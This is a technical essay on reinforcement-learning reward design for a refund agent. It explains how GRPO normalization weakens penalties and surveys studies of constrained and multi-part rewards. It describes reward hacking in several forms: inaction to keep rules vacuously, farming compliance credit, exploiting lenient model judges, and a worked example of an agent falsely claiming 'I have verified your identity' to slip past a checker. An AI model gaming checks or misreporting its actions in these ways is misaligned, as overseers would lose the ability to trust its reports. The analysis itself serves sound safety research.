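The designer of a compliance score sets the penalty for each violation, but GRPO rescales those penalties when it divides by the group's standard deviation. As a result, a penalty of 100 can have almost the same effect as a penalty of 10, and a missing receipt can count as heavily as an unverified refund. Some newer methods drop the division or apply it to each rule separately, which removes part of the distortion. But no formula can penalize a violation that never appears in the sampled attempts.

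### A larger penalty in the same group

Suppose the shop gives a reward of 1 for settling a refund and 0 for failing, and subtracts *L* if the agent paid without verifying the customer. In a group of eight attempts, the agent verifies the customer and settles the refund in four, fails without breaking the rule in three, and settles the refund without verifying the customer in one, which earns 1 − *L*.

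| Attempt | Advantage, *L* = 10 | Advantage, *L* = 100 | Without the division, *L* = 10 | Without the division, *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clean successes | 0.51 | 0.39 | 1.63 | 12.88 |
| Three failures | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 11.88 |
| One unverified refund | −2.62 | −2.65 | −8.38 | −87.13 |

Under standard GRPO, the tenfold penalty hardly changes the violating attempt's advantage, because that attempt's low reward also raises the standard deviation. In a group of *G* attempts, no advantage can fall below $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −2.65 for eight attempts. A penalty of 10 already brings the advantage within about 1% of that limit, which may help explain why Liu's financial assistant did no better with a penalty of 20.

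The larger penalty mostly affects the other seven attempts. With no penalty, a success's advantage would be 2.07 higher than a failure's. The gap shrinks to 0.31 when *L* is 10 and 0.03 when it is 100, so the agent learns almost nothing from the group about how to settle a refund. The three failures even get positive advantages, so training makes them more likely.

### Small faults and grave ones

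Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Suppose seven of eight attempts score 1.00 on the original compliance score, and in the eighth the agent forgets the receipt and scores 0.96. The standard deviation is only 0.013, so the eighth attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. If the agent had paid a stranger instead, the attempt would have scored 0.80 and still gotten −2.65. Raising the serious rule's weight from 5 to 1,000 would not change that advantage. The exchange rate of 5 is preserved only when both faults occur in the same group.

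When a group's rewards take only two values, the advantages depend on which attempts earned the higher value and how many did, but not on the size of the gap. If half the attempts refuse the kettle customer and half pay, the payments get an advantage of +1 under the weighted sum, although they score only 0.04 more than the refusals. A gate reverses the signs, and a fixed penalty of 10 gives the same advantages as the gate.

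This matters most when harm depends on chance. In the draft refund example with the fixed penalty of 10, a group might contain seven attempts that refuse and one that prepares a draft. If nothing goes wrong, the draft scores 0.80, against 0.76 for each refusal, and gets +2.65. If the payment system sends the money early, the draft scores −9.40 and gets −2.65. On average, training on such groups reinforces the draft at any risk below 50%, although its expected reward is higher only when the risk is below about 0.4%. With four drafts and four refusals, the limit is about 25%. Raising the penalty further barely changes the 50% and 25% limits. A very large group would restore the intended limit of about 0.4%, because it would contain roughly the right proportion of failed drafts.

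As Dong and colleagues point out, a larger penalty also has no effect on groups in which nothing goes wrong, and those groups keep rewarding the agent for acting without checking first. Their own method, TAP, keeps the standardized rewards $\tilde r_i$ but gives low ones exponentially more weight:

$$A_i = 1 - G\,\frac{e^{-2\tilde r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2\tilde r_j}}$$

A lone draft now gets about +1.0 if it goes well and −6.9 if it goes badly, so training favours it only if the risk of it going badly is below about 13%. Qwen3-8B trained with TAP caused harm in 66.5% of dangerous attempts on the main benchmark, down from 91.6% before training, and in none of those on the second. But a lone missing receipt would also get −6.9, because TAP makes an agent more cautious about the worst attempt in a group even if that attempt was only untidy.

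### Leaving out the division

The simplest fix is to subtract the group's average without then dividing by its standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this as part of Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). Liu, Chen and colleagues were training models on mathematics, and they objected that the division gives extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong. For the refund agent, dropping the division restores the designer's exchange rate across groups. A lone missing receipt gets −0.035 and a lone unverified refund gets −0.175, five times as much, and the accepted risk for the draft returns to about 0.4%.

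The distortion is smaller for a whole group than for a single attempt. *What Broke & Why* warns that a group split seven to one gets inflated advantages. This is true of the lone attempt, but Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for pass/fail rewards, the size of the group's total update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. A group split seven to one therefore has about two thirds as much influence as an evenly split one, other things being equal. Without division by the standard deviation, it would have 44% as much.

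Without the division, a large penalty such as the −87.13 in the table could outweigh every other attempt in a training batch. *TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, subtracts each group's average but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps the updates at a manageable size, and because all groups share one scale, the unverified refund still counts five times as much as the missing receipt.

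A shared scale also limits the damage from a checker's mistakes. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of agent training, shows that dividing by a group's standard deviation amplifies noise when that deviation is small. If the shop's checker wrongly reports a missing receipt in one of eight identical attempts, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65.

The choice between Dr. GRPO and the standard method may make little difference in ordinary training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on school mathematics. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for the standard method. Its average lead of about 0.01 is smaller than the 0.015 difference between its two runs. The experiment had no rare, heavy penalties, the case where the arithmetic predicts a large effect.

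### Normalizing each part of the reward

Even without the division, a part of the reward that varies a lot can have much more influence than one that varies little. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when the parts are uncorrelated and the group is very large, each part's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals its own standard deviation divided by that of the total. Suppose the refund agent follows each procedural check 90% of the time and makes an unverified refund once in 1,000 attempts. The serious rule has a weight of 5 and each procedural check has a weight of 1, but the rule contributes a standard deviation of 0.16 points and each check contributes 0.30, so the rule has about half the influence of a single check.

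MO-GRPO standardizes each part of the reward within the group and adds them up, so that uncorrelated parts have equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues tested it on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When they trained a small Llama model to translate into Chinese with GRPO or Dr. GRPO, the model learned to raise its readability score by not writing Chinese. The share of non-Chinese output was 14.7% before training. It rose to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr. GRPO, but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

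They also tried a huge penalty for non-Chinese output, and the share of such output fell to 1.2% under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, so a large penalty can work under GRPO. The penalty only has to put bad attempts below good ones in the same group, and many groups would have contained both because this violation was common from the start. Dong and colleagues' hazards were rare, so a penalty had far fewer chances to do this.

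The rules in an operating policy should not all have equal influence. If the shop standardized the scores for all 21 rules separately and added them without weights, a lone missing receipt would again count as much as a lone unverified refund. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style, and leave weights to later work.

GDPO (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardizes each reward within its group, multiplies it by the designer's weight, adds the results, and standardizes the sum across the batch. The paper's main criticism of GRPO is that it discards information. In a group of two attempts, GRPO gives the better one the same advantage whether it earns one more reward than the other or two more. GDPO gives it twice the advantage in the second case, before the batch step.

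On a tool-calling test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and used the required format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format, so removing the division, the simplest fix, can fail badly when a reward has several parts.

Changing a reward's weight could still have little effect. In a mathematics experiment with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on a hard competition test from 53.1% to 57.7%, though overlong answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The shop could use the same kind of gate, rewarding the agent for following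 procedure only when it has kept the serious rule.

### Constrained GRPO

The order of the steps matters even more when a multiplier sets the weights during training. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combine GRPO with cost thresholds and compare two versions. One subtracts the priced costs from the reward and standardizes the result. The other standardizes the reward and each cost separately, then combines them:

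$$A_i = \lambda_R Z_{R,i} - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_{k,i}$$

where $Z_{R,i}$ and $Z_{k,i}$ are attempt *i*'s standardized reward and cost for rule *k*. The weights $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_k$ always add up to 1. If training combines the parts first, the weight that rule *k* effectively receives is not $\lambda_k$ but

$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that rule's cost and $\sigma_S$ that of the combined score, both within the group.

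Their sensitivity theorem describes the effect of increasing one rule's weight. If the algorithm combines the scores before standardizing them, the update shifts toward obeying that rule, but the shared denominator also changes. This rescales the contributions of the reward and all the other rules by an amount that depends on how the rule's violations vary with the combined score. The first table shows an extreme case: raising *L* from 10 to 100 mostly erased the difference between success and failure. If the algorithm standardizes the scores before combining them, the only side effect is that a larger weight for one rule leaves less weight for the rest.

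For the same eight attempts, standardizing success and violation separately and giving each a weight of 0.5 produces advantages of 0.58 for a clean success, −0.46 for a failure and −0.94 for the unverified refund. The gap between success and failure is 2.07 times the success reward's weight, regardless of how the violation affects the group's spread. But the penalty for a violation is still distorted, because it depends on how common violations are in the group. Before weighting, a single violation in eight attempts scores 3.02 below compliance, while each of four violations in eight scores only 2.00 below it.

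Girgis and colleagues first tested both versions in a small grid where an agent must reach a goal while stepping on lava in at most 1% of cases and letting its battery run low in at most 1%. Combining first drove both violations close to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small, and learning was less stable. Standardizing first let violations rise to the limit and gave steadier results across five runs. Girgis and colleagues count this as a success because the agent used the permitted violations to reach the goal. A shop with a serious rule against unverified refunds might still prefer combining first, since an agent trained the other way would issue as many of them as the limit allows.

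The second test trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path. The method required 99% compliance with rules for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction, and it rewarded progress and comfort.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Overall score, ordinary scenes | Overall score, recovery scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
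| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, any serious violation gives 0 | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, equal weights, combined first | 89.1% | 62.5% | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| GRPO, equal weights, standardized first | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Thresholds, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Thresholds, standardized first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
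| Thresholds, PPO instead of GRPO | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

The compliance figures are for ordinary scenes. In the version that combined first, the drivable-area rule's multiplier rose almost to its maximum, yet compliance stayed below the target and the car's progress kept increasing. In the other version, compliance responded within about 1,000 steps. Thresholds helped more than the order of operations did. Neither GRPO version reached 99% on collisions or the drivable area. The PPO version, which trains a second model to predict rewards and costs, avoided collisions better.

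For mathematics, the method rewarded short answers and treated correctness, format and whole-number answers as constraints. The table shows the share of correct answers on the test set.

| Model size | Combined first | Standardized first | GDPO | PPO with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% | 71.2% | 62.9% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 77.0% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 76.8% | 89.1% |

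At 7 billion parameters, combining the parts of the reward before standardizing them produced answers less than half as long, so much of the lost accuracy was traded for brevity. These results are good evidence for standardizing each part before applying a multiplier. They are weaker evidence about serious rules that the agent seldom breaks, because the driving model already left the drivable area in about a fifth of ordinary scenes before this training began.

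### Violations too rare to appear

If an agent makes an unverified refund once in 1,000 attempts, at most 0.8% of groups of eight will contain one. In the other groups, the serious rule has no effect on the advantages, whatever its weight. Groups of 64 would raise the figure only to about 6%. Under a pass/fail reward for the serious rule alone, most groups would produce no update, so the trainer would at least notice the problem. Under a graded score, the trainer could miss it, because those groups still produce updates based on differences in procedure.

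DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all attempts earn the same reward and samples replacements. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, this required 3.5 times as much sampling. For the one-in-1,000 violation and a pass/fail reward, DAPO would have to sample about 125 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to find one useful group.

Dividing by the standard deviation helps maintain training strength when violations are rare. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares how strongly different methods train on a task the model passes with probability *p*. In very large groups, the strength is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO and to $p(1-p)$ for Dr. GRPO. At a violation rate of 0.1%, GRPO retains about 6% of the strength it has at a rate of 50%, while Dr. GRPO retains only 0.4%. A designer who drops the division to preserve differences in severity therefore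 also weakens training against the last few violations.

The training signal also disappears when the agent always breaks the rule. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, found that in half of their groups of eight answers to harmful prompts, every answer was unsafe, so GRPO had no better answer to reinforce. They added safe reference answers for the model to imitate, along with several other changes. The average safety error of Qwen3-4B, which includes needless refusals, fell from 22.6% to 1.7%, compared with 24.9% after ordinary GRPO. If the refund agent paid every kettle customer, the shop could likewise add a few example refusals.

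### Training on more hard cases

The shop could also make rare violations more common in training. Suppose one customer in ten can't prove their identity and the agent refunds 1% of them anyway, so that one customer in 1,000 gets an unverified refund. If the shop trained the agent only on customers who can't prove their identity, 7.7% of groups would contain an unverified refund, about ten times as many as before.

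Whether adding hard cases to training helps depends on the score. Under the original weighted sum, paying the kettle customer scores higher than refusing, so more kettle customers would only teach the agent to pay sooner. The same customers would teach it to refuse if the score used a gate. If violations are limited to 1% of conversations, raising hard cases from 10% to 50% of training would lower the number of violations allowed from one in ten hard cases to one in fifty.

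Dong and colleagues oversampled hazards without changing the goal of training. On their second benchmark and the retail tasks, 40% of training attempts contained a hazard, compared with 10% in deployment, so they reweighted the attempts to match the lower rate. This gives the trainer more examples of harm but doesn't increase the agent's incentive to check. Without the reweighting, oversampling would work like a heavier penalty for undetected hazards. If the reward drops by one point for a check and five for an undetected hazard, checking lowers the expected reward at a hazard rate of 10% but raises it at 40%. The agent would then check many customers unnecessarily, which a shop may be willing to accept for a serious rule.

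Oversampling hard cases also helps only if some attempts handle them well and score above their group's average. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested this for a driving model on 300 hazardous scenes. Even with 32 attempts per scene, only 26.3% of groups had differing rewards, and only 1.3% contained a safe path with an above-average reward. Adding more of these scenes would have taught the model very little about driving safely.

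Near misses could provide more contrast. *ABot-N1* (2026), which trains navigation robots, includes a controlled share of scenes close to obstacles and forbidden areas. Training signals from these scenes are noisy, but the robot needs them to learn where the boundary lies. The shop might find similar cases for its refund agent by adapting the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). This method monitors a language model's internal signals as it writes and shifts sampling toward unfinished answers that look likely to end in a rare failure. The paper uses it to estimate how often failures occur, but the shop could also use it to collect training conversations in which the agent is about to pay a stranger.

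## How else can an agent raise its compliance score?

An agent can raise its compliance score by doing less. For example, it can avoid refunding the wrong person by never issuing refunds. It can also learn to pass the checks without following the rules. Both have happened in training experiments. Weights, gates, priority orders and cost thresholds prevent neither, because they all rely on the breaches that a checker reports. A separate reward for finishing the task usually keeps the agent working, and a better checker reduces false passes, but neither removes the problem completely.

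### Rules that an idle agent keeps

Many rules in an operating policy apply only when the agent does something. An agent complies with "Verify the customer before paying a refund" in any conversation where it pays no refund. Similarly, an answer that makes no claims complies with a rule that every claim must match the shop's records. This is vacuous compliance, in which the agent keeps a rule because the situation it covers never arises.

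Dropping the checks that don't apply fixed the kettle case, but it also raises the reward for vacuous compliance. If the shop drops them in every conversation, an agent that only greets each customer scores 1.00. An agent that does the work and follows each rule 90% of the time averages 0.90, so training on compliance alone would favour the idle agent.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. In one example, an agent crosses a grid and must reach a goal, avoid holes, and visit a "reset" square after any visit to an "act" square. Two eight-move routes meet all three requirements. One visits both squares, and the other avoids the "act" square, so the reset requirement never applies. To tell such routes apart, Bacchiani checks whether a compliant run would still comply if resetting were impossible. The vacuity score is the share of compliant runs that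 would.

For the refund agent, vacuity is the share of conversations that would still comply if verification were impossible, which are those where the agent paid nothing. Suppose the agent breaks no rule in 10,000 conversations before training or in 10,000 after, but the number in which it pays a refund falls from 6,000 to 600. Compliance is 100% both times, but vacuity rises from 40% to 94%. High vacuity isn't always bad, because the agent should refuse customers who can't prove their identity. The shop should therefore calculate it only for customers who can.

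Averaging a score over all time steps can also reward inactivity. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) counts a driving violation only at steps where the rule applies but divides by all steps, so a rule that rarely applies scores high almost automatically. This matters less in the paper itself, which uses the score only to compare two controllers in the same scenes. As with GroundEval's penalty, an agent could raise such a score by adding harmless steps.

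Trained agents do become less active. Liu's financial assistant at first refused too often after preference training, and the agent in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* stopped creating calendar entries that its travel tasks required.

### Penalize the path, reward the outcome

Rewarding the agent for finishing the task gives it a reason to act. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) combines such a reward with a penalty for each forbidden action. The paper considers agents that make phone calls on people's behalf, where a call outside business hours may be wrong but can still settle a dispute. A program checks every action. Breaking a rule puts a penalty of −λ on that action's tokens, and meeting an outstanding requirement earns a credit of +β. The method normalizes these penalties and credits separately from the outcome reward, then combines the two.

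Li and Shi explain the benefit in terms of variance, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If the reward *R* is the outcome *O* plus β times a score Φ for the path, then within a group

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Var}(O) + \beta^2 \operatorname{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta \operatorname{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

When all attempts fail or all succeed, only the middle term is left, so the agent can still learn from a penalty. Li and Shi argue that penalties almost always vary between attempts early in training, when some attempts break a rule and others don't. That is true of common breaches, but not of an unverified refund that happens once in 1,000 attempts.

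In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on the outcome solved the tasks, but in nearly every episode they broke rules, such as the requirement to verify a precondition before acting. With the full method, almost all episodes were free of violations and success stayed high. On TerminalBench, where an agent runs real shell commands and can delete files or databases, harmful actions fell from 3.71 per episode with the outcome reward to 0.66 with the added penalty. The agent also took more productive actions, about 13 per episode instead of 4, so the drop did not come from inactivity. However, the 4-billion-parameter model rarely completed these tasks. It succeeded in 9.7% of episodes with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the noise of five runs. The result is weak evidence about a more capable agent, which might gain more by breaking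 a rule.

Li and Shi trained Qwen3-30B to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that a program can check, and penalized each step that caused an error. When this penalty was the only reward, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because an agent that attempts nothing makes no errors. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. Adding an outcome reward does little to prevent this if the agent never succeeds, since the penalty is then the only part of the reward that varies.

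In airline customer-service tasks modelled on *τ-bench*, an agent trained with generic rules such as "confirm before calling" also stopped making risky tool calls within a few updates. Rules drawn from the airline's own policy prevented this, but agents trained with them did no better on average than one trained on the outcome alone.

Li and Shi derive four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalize a specific bad action that a program can recognize, never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
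2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, so that the agent also learns what to do.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the compliant action during training, and choose a target that is hard to game.

A separate test shows why the fourth rule matters. The agent had to read an access-control file and request access before writing to a protected file. It never read the access-control file by chance, so there was nothing to reinforce, and every method that relied on reward alone failed. A single demonstration raised success on new tasks to 100%.

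### Can an agent farm the credit?

Credit for compliance gives an agent a reason to take unnecessary steps. If the shop gave 0.1 points for each identity check and 1 for a settled refund, ten needless checks would earn as much as settling the refund. Li and Shi's program gives credit only for requirements that are still outstanding, so repeating a check should earn nothing. But an agent can create new requirements. For example, it could open refund forms it doesn't need, verify the customer for each one and then cancel the forms.

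Some of their results look a little like this. In a series of file-handling tasks, agents drifted toward "over-compliant, bloated episodes" if the credits and penalties stayed in place after they had learned to comply, so the full recipe phases both out once compliance levels off. In software repair, an 8-billion-parameter agent fixed essentially no bugs under either reward, but with a credit for running tests it ran them 7.6 times per episode in one run and 12.9 in the other. Li and Shi acknowledge that the credit directly rewards running tests, and they point to a fall in penalized actions as better evidence of learning. A shop that saw many more identity checks but no increase in settled refunds would have good reason to suspect farming.

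Their direct test of gaming was more reassuring. They wrote down the easiest way to game each of five signals, then trained the proof-writing model on each one. One signal rewarded any valid proof step, useful or not. Although this was easy to exploit, the model kept proving theorems in all three runs. The pure penalty failed in all three, and a penalty combined with a credit failed in two. The most consistent signal rewarded progress only if the proof eventually succeeded.

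So inaction was a greater danger than farming in this test. But the test measured how often the model proved theorems, not how many pointless steps it took, and it covered one model with three runs per signal. The shop could remove most of the incentive to farm by giving the credit once per customer, and only if the conversation ends correctly. However, the model would then get no credit to learn from in groups with no successful attempt.

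### A weighted reward for agent safety

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes helpfulness in the safety score. Each trajectory gets a score from −1 to 1 in four categories: its use of tools, the arguments it passes to them, its final response and its helpfulness. The reward is the weighted average of these scores. Helpfulness has no weight for harmful requests and most of the weight for benign ones. If the agent breaks a strict criterion in one category, that whole category gets a penalty score, but the others still count.

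They trained three models with GRPO on 2,353 synthetic tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful. The table gives the average risk score on four safety tests (lower is better), followed by a score for correct tool use (higher is better).

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 / 83.7 | 54.8 / 85.3 | 37.1 / 68.4 |
| GRPO, simple reward for refusing or using safe tools | 24.2 / 80.8 | 26.4 / 81.2 | 24.6 / 0.0 |
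| Preference pairs chosen by the RUBAS score | 37.6 / 60.7 | 11.8 / 0.2 | 6.9 / 0.0 |
| GRPO, RUBAS reward | 15.9 / 79.5 | 24.8 / 82.5 | 28.2 / 71.0 |

The RUBAS reward made all three models safer and kept them useful, which is good evidence that a weighted score can train safer agents. On Qwen3-14B, though, it did only slightly better than the simple reward. The two lowest risk scores, 11.8 and 6.9, belong to models that had stopped working, so a team that looked only at violations would choose one of them. These models repeated themselves or made no tool calls, and an agent that can't use tools can do little harm with them.

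An agent can also offset a breach by being helpful if helpfulness is part of a weighted sum. For sensitive requests, which are legitimate but risky, tool safety and helpfulness each have a weight of 2.5 out of 8.5. If the penalty score is −1, an agent that completes the request with a forbidden tool call but does everything else perfectly gets 0.41, the same as an agent that stays safe but doesn't help at all.

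RUBAS subtracts another 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning. Loye and colleagues added this penalty because a model might drop its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria, which is another way of complying by doing less. Their ablations don't cover the penalty, so its effect is unknown. It applies only when the reasoning is empty, so one stock sentence would avoid it. A finished attempt can score as low as −1 even with its reasoning intact, while an attempt that runs out of space always gets −0.5. An agent heading for a score below −0.5 could therefore gain by never finishing.

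### Breaches that the checker misses

A penalty affects training only when the checker notices the breach. If it notices with probability *d* and the penalty is *L*, the average loss is *dL*, which is the effective penalty. A breach that gains *g* elsewhere in the score is worthwhile when

$$g > dL$$

Refunding the kettle customer without verification gains the agent six procedural points. If the serious rule has a weight of 25, the agent loses more than it gains under a perfect checker. But if the checker catches only a fifth of unverified refunds, the penalty averages 5 points, so issuing the refund scores higher on average. When the checker misses the breach, the agent also gets a perfect score, because the checker finds no violations.

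| Scheme | Paying scores higher if the checker catches fewer than |
|---|---|
| Weight of 25 | 24% of unverified refunds |
| Weight of 100 | 6% |
| Gate | 24% |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | 2.4% |
| Strict priority order | Only if it catches none |

Under a cost threshold, missed breaches instead let the agent commit more of them. If the limit is 1% of conversations and the checker catches half the breaches, the agent can make unverified refunds in 2% of conversations without exceeding the limit.

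The detection rate also falls during training, because training removes the breaches that the checker catches and leaves the others. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 customers can't prove their identity, and the agent pays them all. In 90 cases it simply pays, and the checker catches 95% of these. In the other ten it first falsely writes "I have verified your identity", and the checker catches only 5% of these. The checker reports 86 of the 100 breaches.

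With a weight of 25, the effective penalty is 23.75 points for paying without the false statement and 1.25 for paying after it. A refund gains six points, which exceeds only the second penalty, so training teaches the agent to make the false statement every time. The checker then reports five breaches instead of 86, although the agent still pays all 100 people. A larger penalty would help only if it exceeded 120 points, and a checker that verified whether the identity lookup actually happened would help much more.

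### Weak and strong checkers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for written answers in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with a weighted checklist. The runs differed only in topic and in the model that checked the answers, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models judged the same answers but had no influence on training.

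The exploitation rate, measured every 25 training steps, covers the criteria that an answer had newly passed according to the training checker. It is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passes among all judgments before training, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Wrong passes among all judgments before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
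| Exploitation rate during training, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate during training, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

New passes contain far more errors than judgments in general, so a designer who saw only the first two rows would underestimate the problem. With the weak checker, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation. With the strong checker, the exploitation rate did not rise, but roughly a fifth of new passes were still wrong.

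The largest group of errors, 36.0% of about 53,000, came from criteria with several parts, where the checker passed an answer that met only some of the parts. In another 34.6%, the checker credited something the answer didn't state, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or a loosely relevant passage. The weak checker made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the mix was nearly the same. The refund agent's policy also has rules with several parts, such as verifying a customer by name and postcode. A checker could pass an agent that asked only for the name. The shop should test each part separately and count the rule as followed only if every part passes. Awarding points for each part would again give the agent partial credit for half an identity check.

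Stronger checking did not make the answers better overall. Three judges compared the medical model trained with the strong checker to the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when asked for their overall opinion without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this imbalance encouraged long answers, but they describe the evidence as correlational.

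The panel's agreement with human experts was also imperfect, at about 80 on a 100-point measure, and each setting had only one training run. Still, these results separate checker errors from gaps in the policy. A better checker reduces false passes, but it can't penalize a fault that the policy doesn't mention.

### Credit for saying the right thing

Model judges can pass answers that lack the required content. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 medical answers that had passed a criterion and used another model to delete whatever the criterion required, leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the answers it had passed before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini still passed 69.8%. In one example, the criterion required asking where the patient lived, and the judge passed an edited answer that only said guidelines differ between regions.

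A single false pass can reverse what training teaches. Suppose the agent refuses the kettle customer in three attempts and pays in a fourth, and the serious rule has a weight of 25. The paying attempt has an advantage of −1.73, but if the judge wrongly passes it on the serious rule, its advantage becomes +1.73. To address this, Fan and Yoon have the judge score whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains what the criterion requires, and whether evidence supports it. They then use the lowest of the three scores.

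Models also learn to claim that they have complied. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found answers that claimed to be correct and regraded them with stricter instructions. The judge had to quote supporting text for each content criterion and could not give credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. This would not be enough for the refund agent, because the judge could quote the agent's own statement, "I have verified your identity", as support. The judge would have to quote the result of the identity lookup, which the agent can't write for itself.

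### Programs and model judges

A program that checks the tool log is unaffected by what the agent says about itself. In a customer-service experiment, Li and Shi compared such a program with a judge that was a copy of the agent's own model. The judge found every breach that the program found, and 94% of the breaches it reported were real. Agents trained with the judge's penalties averaged about 0.94 violations per episode and completed no tasks, while those trained with the program's penalties averaged 0.38 violations and completed 33% of tasks. Li and Shi attribute the difference to the 6% of the judge's reports that were false. The comparison is less reliable than the averages suggest, because the program's results varied widely across its three runs. The spread in success rates is what would result if one run completed every task and the other two completed none.

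False reports can certainly push an agent toward inaction. Suppose the shop pays 1 for settling a refund that a customer is owed, 0 for doing nothing, and subtracts 10 for a reported unverified refund. If the checker wrongly reports a share *f* of properly verified refunds, a perfectly compliant agent earns an average of

$$1 - 10f$$

If the false-report rate is above 10%, the agent would do better to pay nobody. With a penalty of 100, that limit falls to 1%. A designer who raises the penalty to make up for missed breaches therefore also needs a checker that makes fewer false reports.

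Checking programs make mistakes too. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, 71 successful training attempts contained a call that the program would have refused. In 26 of them, that call made the change the user had requested. The program also permits payments to anyone already in the account's history, even when an attacker requested the payment through hidden instructions. The paper recommends replaying the untrained agent's attempts through the program before training, to find requested actions that the program refuses. A program can also check the wrong thing, as Palumbo and colleagues showed for the *τ²-Bench* scorer, which misses many ordering errors. An error like this affects every case of the same kind, so it is easy for training to exploit but also easy to reproduce and correct.

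Programs can't detect some faults. Liu's checker, for example, missed the financial assistant's speculation about a client's mood. In Li and Shi's airline tasks, a program could check whether a change was allowed but not whether it was the one the customer wanted. The agent's own model predicted such failures from finished conversations much better than the rules did, scoring 0.63 against 0.23 on a measure that balances missed failures and false alarms. But when Li and Shi used the model's judgments as the training reward, the agent's performance fell to zero.

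For the refund agent, a program should therefore check whether a successful identity lookup came before the payment. A model judge could still review a sample of conversations for faults the program can't detect. Its reports would be more useful as feedback for the person who maintains the policy than as a reward, because the agent can't learn to exploit a judge whose verdicts never affect its training.

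## How can a scoring scheme be tested under optimization pressure?

Before any training, a designer can test a scoring scheme by sampling many attempts at the same task, picking the one with the highest score, and checking whether it broke a serious rule. Picking from more attempts applies more optimization pressure, or a stronger push toward high scores. In the kettle case, as the number of attempts grows, the original weighted sum soon gives the highest score to a forbidden refund. A gate prevents this until the attempts include a violation that the checker missed. The designer can also compare pairs of attempts, alter recorded attempts, and count serious violations separately during training. Harder test cases can reveal failures that the designer did not foresee.

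### The best of *n* attempts

Suppose the untrained refund agent pays the kettle customer in 5% of attempts and refuses in the rest. Under the weighted sum, paying scores 0.80 and refusing scores 0.76, so if any of *n* attempts pays, a paying attempt wins. The winner therefore contains an unverified refund with probability

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

With a gate and a perfect checker, any attempt that pays scores 0, so the highest-scoring of the *n* attempts contains a violation only if all of them do. If the checker instead misses one violation in ten and scores it as full compliance, 0.5% of attempts break the serious rule and still score 1.00, higher than any refusal.

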